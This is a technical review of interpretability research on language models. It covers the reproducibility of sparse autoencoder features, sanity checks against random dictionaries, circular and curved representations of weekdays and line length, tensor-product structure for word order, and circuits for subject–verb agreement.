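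These tests favour SpaDE because Hindupur and colleagues built it for the properties of their artificial data. They also tested only mutually exclusive concepts, with each word having one part of speech and each image belonging to one class. In superposition, several features are present at once, and their sum may be far from every prototype. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is the best encoder in general, but their results show that an SAE can miss a concept because of the shape of its encoder. Real models may contain such concepts. The days of the week, for example, appear to lie on a circle.

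### Changing only the random seed

A canonical dictionary should also be the same each time an SAE is trained. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Because latents have no particular order, the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent with a unique one in the other SAE to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired the same two latents, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

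In a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

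Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, matching 94% of latents between SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to that study's smaller dictionaries and ReLU encoders. In their own experiments, larger dictionaries agreed less, and TopK SAEs agreed less than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. Longer training improved agreement.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents come back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, and counted a latent as reappearing if another run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. Results for other designs varied:

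| SAE design | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The more stable designs in this table tend to reconstruct the activations less well, but not always. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80, and only 4% of its latents were unstable, compared with 12% for TopK.

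Unstable latents also contribute less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and this still did less damage than removing the stable ones. Many unstable latents respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

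The unstable latents from different runs still span much the same region of activation space, so they are not just noise. This region has fewer dimensions than the one the stable latents span. Each run seems to find different axes within it, much as the dog-and-cat network had different neurons after a rotation. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs nearly always found the other 80, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared region can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

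Very few latents were stable in SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, so reproducibility distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. Automatic descriptions don't reliably distinguish the two, because a language model could still describe many of the random network's latents well enough to predict when they would be active.

### Comparison with random dictionaries

If latents from an untrained network can look meaningful, other signs of a good SAE may be misleading too. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by randomizing parts of the SAE rather than the network. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions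 could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values.

Some scores were about the same without full training. Descriptions of soft-frozen latents predicted when they would be active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for fully trained latents. Researchers also test SAEs by using the single best latent to predict a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. In one comparison, an SAE with a fixed random decoder and a fully trained SAE both scored 70% on this test. Some latents will track the concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from.

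Other scores depended on which part was random. One test swaps latent values between "Paris" and another city, such as Tokyo, so that the model gives Japan as Paris's country but still gives French as its language.

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts about a city (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

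Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs, but on these two measures only the soft-frozen version comes close, and it is less random than it sounds because it can still learn a good deal. Each of its directions must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, and turning it by 37 degrees can raise its similarity to that feature to about 0.6. The scores for descriptions and for single latents are the weakest evidence of whether an SAE has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

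They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each SAE also had 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features.

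When the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Two TopK SAEs trained on such data would agree almost completely. They agree far less when trained on real language model activations, so those activations probably don't consist of independent, equally common features, each with its own direction.

### The latents that matter most

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) sets out what a dictionary of "atomic interpretable units" would need. Latents should correspond one to one with concepts, with no concept missing and no latent unused, and only a few latents should be active on any one input.

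Most evaluations weight all latents equally, although some account for far more of the activation than others. In the median SAE that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation strength on an average input. Zhang and Wang therefore ranked latents by their average share of the total and compared the top quarter with the rest in more than 600 SAEs.

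For each latent, a language model read a description and ranked three passages by how strongly they would activate it. It got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the most heavily used quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest, where guessing would give about 17%. By this measure, the most heavily used latents were slightly less clear than the others, though the difference was not significant for JumpReLU SAEs or for one other design.

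Latents in the top quarter also had more near-duplicates, typically 1.64 times as many as the average active latent. In an SAE trained on Pythia 160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, yet their directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the activations made the network more likely to predict "aim" in a set of test prompts. An explanation that lists only one of these latents would tie the effect to a particular grammatical context, even though latents for different contexts have much the same effect.

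### Features of the activations and features of the model

None of these tests shows whether the network computes with the units that an SAE finds. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that it often doesn't. An SAE is usually trained on one layer's activations to find "features of the activations", the units that best describe patterns in those activations. "Features of the model" are the units in which the network's computation is simplest, and finding them requires information about what later layers do with the activations.

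One example is a network that computes a function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In the training data, every pair lies on a complicated curve, but the network does not use this relationship. An SAE could learn latents for parts of the curve because they describe the data efficiently, even though nothing in the network's computation depends on them.

Even when the network uses a curve, an SAE may divide it up differently than the network does. The post's example is a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents could reconstruct the curve well by cutting it into 500 short pieces. The network might instead use 100 directions that represent most of the curve coarsely and a few important stretches in fine detail. The activations alone don't show which stretches are important.

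The last example is a layer that approximates $x^2$. The post uses ten neurons, but three are enough to show the problem. Let the neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, and let the outgoing weights be 1, 2 and 2:

| $x$ | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 |

The next layer receives only the weighted sum. Changing the last activation to (5, 1, 1) would still give 9, so two of the three dimensions have no effect on later layers. An SAE is trained to reconstruct all three, and nothing in that training favors the direction (1, 2, 2). Here a researcher could read that direction from the outgoing weights. This would be much harder in a layer like the one in the post's larger version, where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in superposition.

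Readers of the post raised several objections, including that researchers can test a latent by changing it and watching the output. This test would expose a latent whose direction the network ignores, such as one at right angles to (1, 2, 2) in the $x^2$ example. It helps less with the unused curve, since moving along the curve changes $x$ and $y$, which the network uses. The authors replied that a direction close to a true feature would also change the output, so passing the test doesn't show that a latent is the right unit. That seems correct, but the test does rule out some wrong units.

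Another reader pointed out that gradients can solve the $x^2$ example. The gradient of the output, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each neuron, always points along the outgoing weights. In the three-neuron version, it is (1, 2, 2) for every input. This is consistent with the post's argument that researchers need to take the later computation into account, because the gradients come from that computation.

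The most practical objection was that a dictionary can be useful even if it isn't the network's own. A person may want to know that a model represents "red" and "square", whatever units it computes with. The authors answered that neurons would then be just as useful, since every direction is some combination of them. The reader replied that people can't read concepts off raw neurons, and that knowing which concepts a model represents would be valuable even without knowing how it organises them. This seems a fair defence of using SAEs to explore what a model represents, but it is much less help to someone who wants to know how the model reaches an answer. Leask and colleagues also think SAEs may still be useful, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

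The authors agreed that they had no decisive argument, which is why the title includes "may be". They suggest using information from more than one layer. One approach, described in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), is end-to-end training, which rewards an SAE for preserving the network's output. Another is the transcoder, a sparse model that imitates what a layer computes. The authors think such methods are a step in the right direction but don't yet solve the problem. A reader gave the example of a layer that only rotates a curve, without using its shape. A transcoder trained on that layer could still cut the curve into pieces and learn how each piece rotates.

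## Weekdays, line lengths and word order: concepts that are not single directions

The days of the week are the best-studied example of a concept that seems to lie on a curve. A single direction can represent a quantity that runs from low to high, such as temperature, but the week has no lowest day. Suppose a network stored each day as a strength $s$ along one direction, and a linear rule $s \mapsto as + d$ turned each day into the next. Seven steps return to the same day, so applying the rule seven times must leave every strength unchanged. That requires $a^7 = 1$, so $a = 1$, and then $7d = 0$, so $d = 0$. The rule therefore changes nothing, and all seven days would have the same strength.

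Two dimensions are enough to represent the weekly cycle. If the days sit evenly around a circle, a turn of about 51.4 degrees moves each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. A network could also give each day its own direction, but if those seven directions were at right angles, Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Friday.

### Weekdays and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place might split in the first way, and a set of dog breeds with one direction each would split in the second. The seven days of the week,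 arranged as points on a circle, don't split in either way. A day's horizontal position limits its vertical position to one or two values, so the two coordinates are not independent. A straight line passes through at most two of the seven points, so no choice of axes makes one coordinate zero for most days.

The search used SAEs. The sparsity penalty favours representing a circle with more than two latents spaced around it, because two latents spanning its plane would both be active for almost every day. Neighbouring latents on the circle have similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found three that arranged concepts in order around a circle: one for the days, one for the months, and one for the years of the twentieth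 century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

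The researchers then fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the starting day or month. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Editing the circle usually worked better than replacing the five directions in which the activations vary most. That comparison somewhat favours the circle, because the five-direction version left the rest of the activation unchanged, where the original day may still have been encoded.

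They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the answer depended on the angle. They then repeated the experiment with the plane that the SAE had found in layer 8. In that layer, the plane worked slightly less well than a circle fitted to the task, but in layer 6 it worked much better than the fitted circle, which had almost no effect there.

### Adding months as numbers

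Engels and colleagues took these results as evidence that the circles are the basic units of the calculation. The interventions show that a model reads the starting day from the circle, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the later steps in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition. For "six months after August", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

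The best evidence comes from patching activations between addition problems and month questions. The researchers located the part of the activation that carries the result in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. When they copied it from a month question into an addition problem, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time (counting answers that were too high by exactly 100) and never named a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to March. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, patching from it often produced the right sum, so the error on those prompts came in converting the sum to a month.

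A circle for the answer doesn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition. The model stores the sum in repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 12. In layer 18, 28 neurons perform most of the addition. When Feucht and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. So the circle describes well how this model represents a month, but not how it adds. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

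### The space between two days

If the circle is continuous, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues saw a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026) tested the idea in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the days are seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

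Naming an hour also shifted the day only slightly, by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as far. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. Moving it equally far along the direction that separates late hours from early ones, which lies outside the plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

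Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations between the weekdays on the circle either. For a prompt such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it towards the other day. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

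They also moved activations steadily around the circle in layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In layer 28, close to the output, the same test produced a smooth change, which explains why earlier work had found smooth behaviour. The step-like change in layer 2 is weaker evidence than the hour experiment, since much of it comes from the scores the model gives to the day names. There are also only seven weekdays, so a quantity with many values might behave differently.

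### Counting the characters in a line

Line length is such a quantity. Emails, court rulings and computer code often have a fixed line width, so a language model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. But it receives only tokens, not their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line endings.

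One of their examples has a limit of 50 characters and a last line that is 42 characters long so far. Adding a space and "tin" would make it 46 characters, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would make it 51, so the model should start a new line. To get this right, the model needs the number of characters so far, the width of earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of the word it is about to write.

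In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten tracked the number of characters so far in the line. Each was active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider for longer lines. For most counts, two of the ten were active.

Overlapping ranges like these suggested a curve. The researchers took text wrapped at many different widths and averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten latents were spaced along it. Rebuilding the activations from those latents alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the latents.

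The model stores the count along a curve, although a linear probe had earlier explained 98.5% of the count's variance using a single direction. A linear probe finds the one direction that best predicts the count, and that direction predicts it well if the curve generally runs one way.

Two experiments showed that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions from an early layer hurt predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line, even when the researchers changed only those six dimensions.

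The curve is a compromise between storing the 150 counts along a straight line and giving each count its own direction. It keeps all the vectors about the same length, and its bends separate nearby counts. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart, or the activation for 150 would have to be far larger than the one for 1. Separate directions would take up 150 dimensions.

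### Rotating one curve to meet another

The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which the model stores on a second curve at each line break. How strongly an attention head reads from an earlier token depends on the dot product of a vector computed from the current token and one computed from the earlier token. If the model stored both numbers along a single direction, the dot product for a count of 45 would be proportional to 45 × 50 for a width of 50 and to 45 × 100 for a width of 100. It would be larger for the line with more room left, so the head couldn't use it to detect that the limit is near.

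Now put the numbers on a circle, with 2 degrees for each character, so that a count $i$ is at $2i$ degrees and a width $k$ is at $2k$ degrees. If the head first turns the count by 10 degrees, the dot product is

$$\cos\big(2(i + 5) - 2k\big),$$

with the angle in degrees. This is largest when $k - i = 5$. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters are left, whatever the width of the line.

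Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something similar with the real curves. In the residual stream, the vector for a count was most similar to the vector for the same width, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After the weights of one of these heads transformed both sets of vectors, each count lined up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

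One head isn't enough to determine the number of characters left, because the first head's output was about the same with 5 left as with 17. Other heads have different offsets, and their outputs differ in cases like these, so the sum of the heads' outputs is different for every number of characters left.

The model finally decides whether to break the line by comparing the characters left with the length of the next word. Late in the network, the two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular parts of activation space, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The researchers drew a boundary from averages, and on real text it scored a true line break higher than a non-break 91% of the time.

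The same mechanism can be described in terms of latents or curves:

| Step | Latents | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Counting characters | Ten latents with overlapping ranges | A position on one curve |
| Detecting the limit | Many links between count latents and width latents | A rotation that lines up two curves |
| Deciding to break the line | Latents that raise or lower the score for a new line | A flat boundary |

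Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions true, but say the one with latents carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks a single rotation into many separate links. But they needed the latents to find the curves. They had started with probes and patching and made little progress, partly because they didn't yet know that the model stores the count and the width separately. Once they knew what to look for, they could average activations by count and draw the curve. Averaging this way is much harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

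The account also led the researchers to a way of disrupting the model's predictions. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break back to the previous one. In records of code changes, they attend back to the symbols "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" in the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in all. Most had only a moderate effect. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those were associated with code or used as separators.

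T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports SAE latents that also peak at particular positions in the line. Automatic descriptions of these latents often left out their role in counting. A description based on one latent's examples is unlikely to capture a role that only makes sense for the group.

### Spanning a curve or tiling it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) describes two ways a dictionary can represent a curve. It can span the curve with a small, fixed group of latents that are active everywhere on it and whose strengths give the position. Or it can tile the curve with many latents, each active on one stretch, as in the line-length study.

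If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with each day at an angle $\theta$, two latents along the horizontal and vertical axes can span the circle. Latent strengths can't be negative, so the two strengths are $1 + \cos\theta$ and $1 + \sin\theta$, and the decoder adds a constant vector $(-1, -1)$ to give exactly $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Seven latents, each pointing at one day, can tile the circle just as accurately. The two spanning latents are both active for every day, with a total strength that averages 2, while tiling activates only one latent per day, at strength 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours tiling, even though it takes more latents and no longer shows that the days form a circle.

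Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations that mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs came closest to spanning the shapes when about four latents were active per input. With fewer active latents, the SAEs split each shape among unrelated latents. With many more, redundant latents became active together and no small group accounted for a shape, which the researchers call dilution.

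They then trained five designs of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where they had found curves for temperature, age, colour, years and other concepts. In all five, rebuilding a curve took far more latents than the curve had dimensions, so they class these SAEs as diluted. On the curve for years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active once a decade, and others that carried information about the decade.

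The latents for one curve need not point in similar directions, so grouping them by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss some. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after accounting for the activity of the other latents. For colours, days and temperature, this separated the three sets of latents much more clearly than similarity of direction did. The comparison shows that grouping by direction can fail, but not how often, since it used only three latents for each concept and grouping by direction did find the weekday circle in GPT-2. Bhalla and colleagues' method also found a curve that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

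Individual latents differed between SAEs, but the layout of each curve was similar. Latents can tile the same curve in many equally good ways, which could help explain why they change from one training run to the next. This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents from different runs cover much the same region.

A smooth path through activation space is not always a meaningful curve. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average and saw the probabilities of the day names change smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that such smoothness depends on the layer, so it is weak evidence that the points in between are meaningful.

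The SpaDE encoder tiles curves with points instead of directions, which takes more latents when an activation contains two curves at once. If an activation contains both a weekday and a month, directions can represent them with 7 + 12 = 19 latents, because the two parts add. Each point has to match the whole activation, so points need one latent for each of the 7 × 12 = 84 combinations. Bhalla and colleagues therefore rule out such encoders for finding the separate curves in a mixture.

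### Who chases whom

Word order is a harder case for single directions, because it concerns how concepts relate, not only which are present. If a sentence's activation were the sum of one fixed vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation, since the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, get around this by multiplying before adding. Each word, or filler, has a vector $f$, and each position, or role, has a vector $r$. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table of every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, −1). Then "cats" as subject is

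$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} \otimes \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding "dogs" as the object gives the first table below. The second table is for "dogs chase cats". Both tables omit the verb, which has the same role in the two sentences.

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3 & -3\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}3 & 3\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 3 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

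The first column is the plain sum (4, 3) in both tables, and the second column records the order. Adding the two columns and halving the result gives the subject, which is (1, 2), or "cats", in the first table and (3, 1), or "dogs", in the second. Subtracting the second column from the first and halving the result gives the object.

A network's activation need not look like such a table. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, allow for this with the formula

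$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The matrix $W$ maps the table linearly to a vector of any length, and $b$ shifts that vector. Each number in the activation may then depend on every word, so nobody could identify the roles by looking at single neurons. Lee and colleagues' Othello probe uses the same idea, with separate vectors for squares and labels.

### Putting the formula inside a network

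McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to test whether networks have this structure. The researcher first chooses the fillers and roles. Training then adjusts the vectors $f$ and $r$, along with $W$ and $b$, to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's activations. Finally, the researcher replaces those activations with the formula's output and checks whether the network still gives the right answer.

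They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each role gave a letter's distance from both ends of the list, the formula's average accuracy was at least 97.3% across four network designs and three tasks. Roles based on a letter's neighbours did worse, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 distance roles, so the high accuracy doesn't come only from having more numbers to adjust. But a rich set of roles can imitate a simpler one, so a good score doesn't prove that the network uses those exact roles.

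The researchers next studied seven language models (Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1), using the activation at the full stop, which should hold information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that activation, then gave the decoder the formula's output. The decoder perfectly reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" in all seven models.

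For more complicated sentences, the decoder often did better with the formula than with the real activations it had learned from. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96% with the formula and 71% with the real activations. McCoy and colleagues think the models follow the structure only approximately and the formula gives a cleaner version of it. That is plausible, but a separate decoder can't show whether the language model itself uses the structure.

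They therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, using arithmetic, logic, computer code and three kinds of grammatical change. In every layer, they replaced the activations for all the text except the instructions and fixed wording. This time each activation represented its own token and all the earlier ones, with roles designed for the task. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

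If the formula is right, it should also be possible to change one part of a sentence and leave the rest alone. Take "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To move the adjective, the researchers subtract its old contribution from the activation $x$ and add a new one:

$$x' = x - W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}).$$

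GPT-OSS should then give the same output as it would for "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the task of putting sentences into the present tense, this worked for 98% of adjectives and about 96% of relative clauses. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks was 90.3%.

These edits changed the activations of every token that should carry a trace of the moved word. When the researchers changed only the word's own token, replacing one word with another worked nearly as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at its own token and spread its role over the words that follow.

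### A separate direction for each word in each role

Someone who prefers single directions could reply that the network has a separate direction for each combination, for example one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". A plain sum of these would distinguish the two sentences without tensor products. The formula already provides such directions, since $W(f \otimes r)$ is a fixed vector for each pair of $f$ and $r$. The disagreement is about whether these vectors are unrelated or follow a pattern.

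McCoy and colleagues first argue that the pattern requires learning fewer vectors. With the 300 nouns and 12 roles in their list experiments, a separate direction for each noun in each role would require 3,600 vectors, while the pattern needs only 312 and the matrix $W$. The difference would be far larger with a full vocabulary. This argument isn't decisive, because superposition can fit many more directions than dimensions into a space.

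Their second argument is an experiment in which they trained the formula again without certain pairs, for instance leaving out every list with C in third place, and then tested it on examples containing those pairs. If each pair had an unrelated direction, the formula would have no way to predict the missing ones. At best, it could place the familiar letters correctly and guess the positions of the others. Three unfamiliar pairs can be arranged in six ways, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

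The formula did much better than that in all seven language models, and in GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. It also did much better in the letter networks, except for the Transformers trained to interleave. As a check, the researchers built networks whose structure they knew. The formula predicted unseen pairs when the network combined words and roles systematically, and failed when each pair had its own unrelated vector.

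That answers the strong form of the objection for most of these networks. A dictionary with one latent for each pair could still rebuild the activations, but it wouldn't show that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" share a word. The experiment doesn't rule out that the networks also have separate directions for some pairs. It also doesn't distinguish the tensor product from several other proposed ways of combining words with roles, because they are special cases of the same formula.

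The pairs that McCoy and colleagues left out when fitting the formula had still appeared in the networks' own training, so the results describe how networks represent familiar combinations. Networks often handle unfamiliar ones poorly. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, in which networks trained with "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object.

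## Subject–verb agreement drawn as a graph of neurons or of learned features

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, and language models usually get this right even when another noun comes in between. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next word should be "does", although "managers" is plural and closer. The tensor product formula describes how a network might store which noun is the subject, but not the steps that turn a singular subject into a singular verb. Researchers show these steps by drawing a circuit, a small part of the network's computation graph that can produce one behaviour without the rest. Two groups have drawn circuits for subject–verb agreement, and they reached different conclusions about whether circuits made of neurons have to be much larger than circuits made of SAE latents.

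### How to find a circuit

The search starts from a list of candidate nodes, such as all the attention heads, all the neurons or all the latents of a set of SAEs. The later steps only score the nodes on this list, so the search can't find one that the researcher left out. Mueller and colleagues treat choosing a type of unit and searching among units of that type as separate decisions.

To score the candidates, a researcher takes two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measures how strongly the network prefers "are" to "is". Call this preference $m$. The effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the researcher patches in its value from the second input. A network can have millions of candidates, and each patch takes a separate run. The gradient, or slope, of $m$ gives a quick estimate for all of them at once:

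$$\text{effect}(a) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{patch}}$ are the node's values on the first and second inputs. The estimate fails when the slope changes between these values. Suppose $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2)$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 5. The true effect is 3, but the slope at 1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A slower method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points from one value to the other. With ten points (5, 4.6, 4.2, ..., 1.4), the slope is 1 at eight of them, and the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

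The researcher keeps the nodes whose effect exceeds some threshold and prunes the connections between them in the same way. To test the resulting circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and run the network again. If $m(M)$ is the score of the whole network and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every node set to its average, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

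If the whole network scores 5, the fully averaged network scores 1 and the circuit scores 4, the faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. A second test averages out the circuit and keeps everything else, and the same formula should then give a value near 0. A higher value means the rest of the network can do much of the task without the circuit.

### Circuits of latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this method to Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using four kinds of sentence:

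| Structure | Start of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Their candidates were latents from SAEs for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so they added the remaining error as a separate node. The latents, the error and a constant add up exactly to the original activation, so describing the network this way doesn't change its output.

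In Pythia, 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference for the correct verb, and in Gemma, 500 did. With neurons instead of latents, it took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Removing a few latents destroyed the preference, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Crowdworkers also rated Pythia's latents as easier to interpret than its neurons.

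These counts make the latents look somewhat better than they should, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector and can carry as much information as all the neurons at that point in the network. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and the circuits did much worse without the error nodes from the residual stream. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations.

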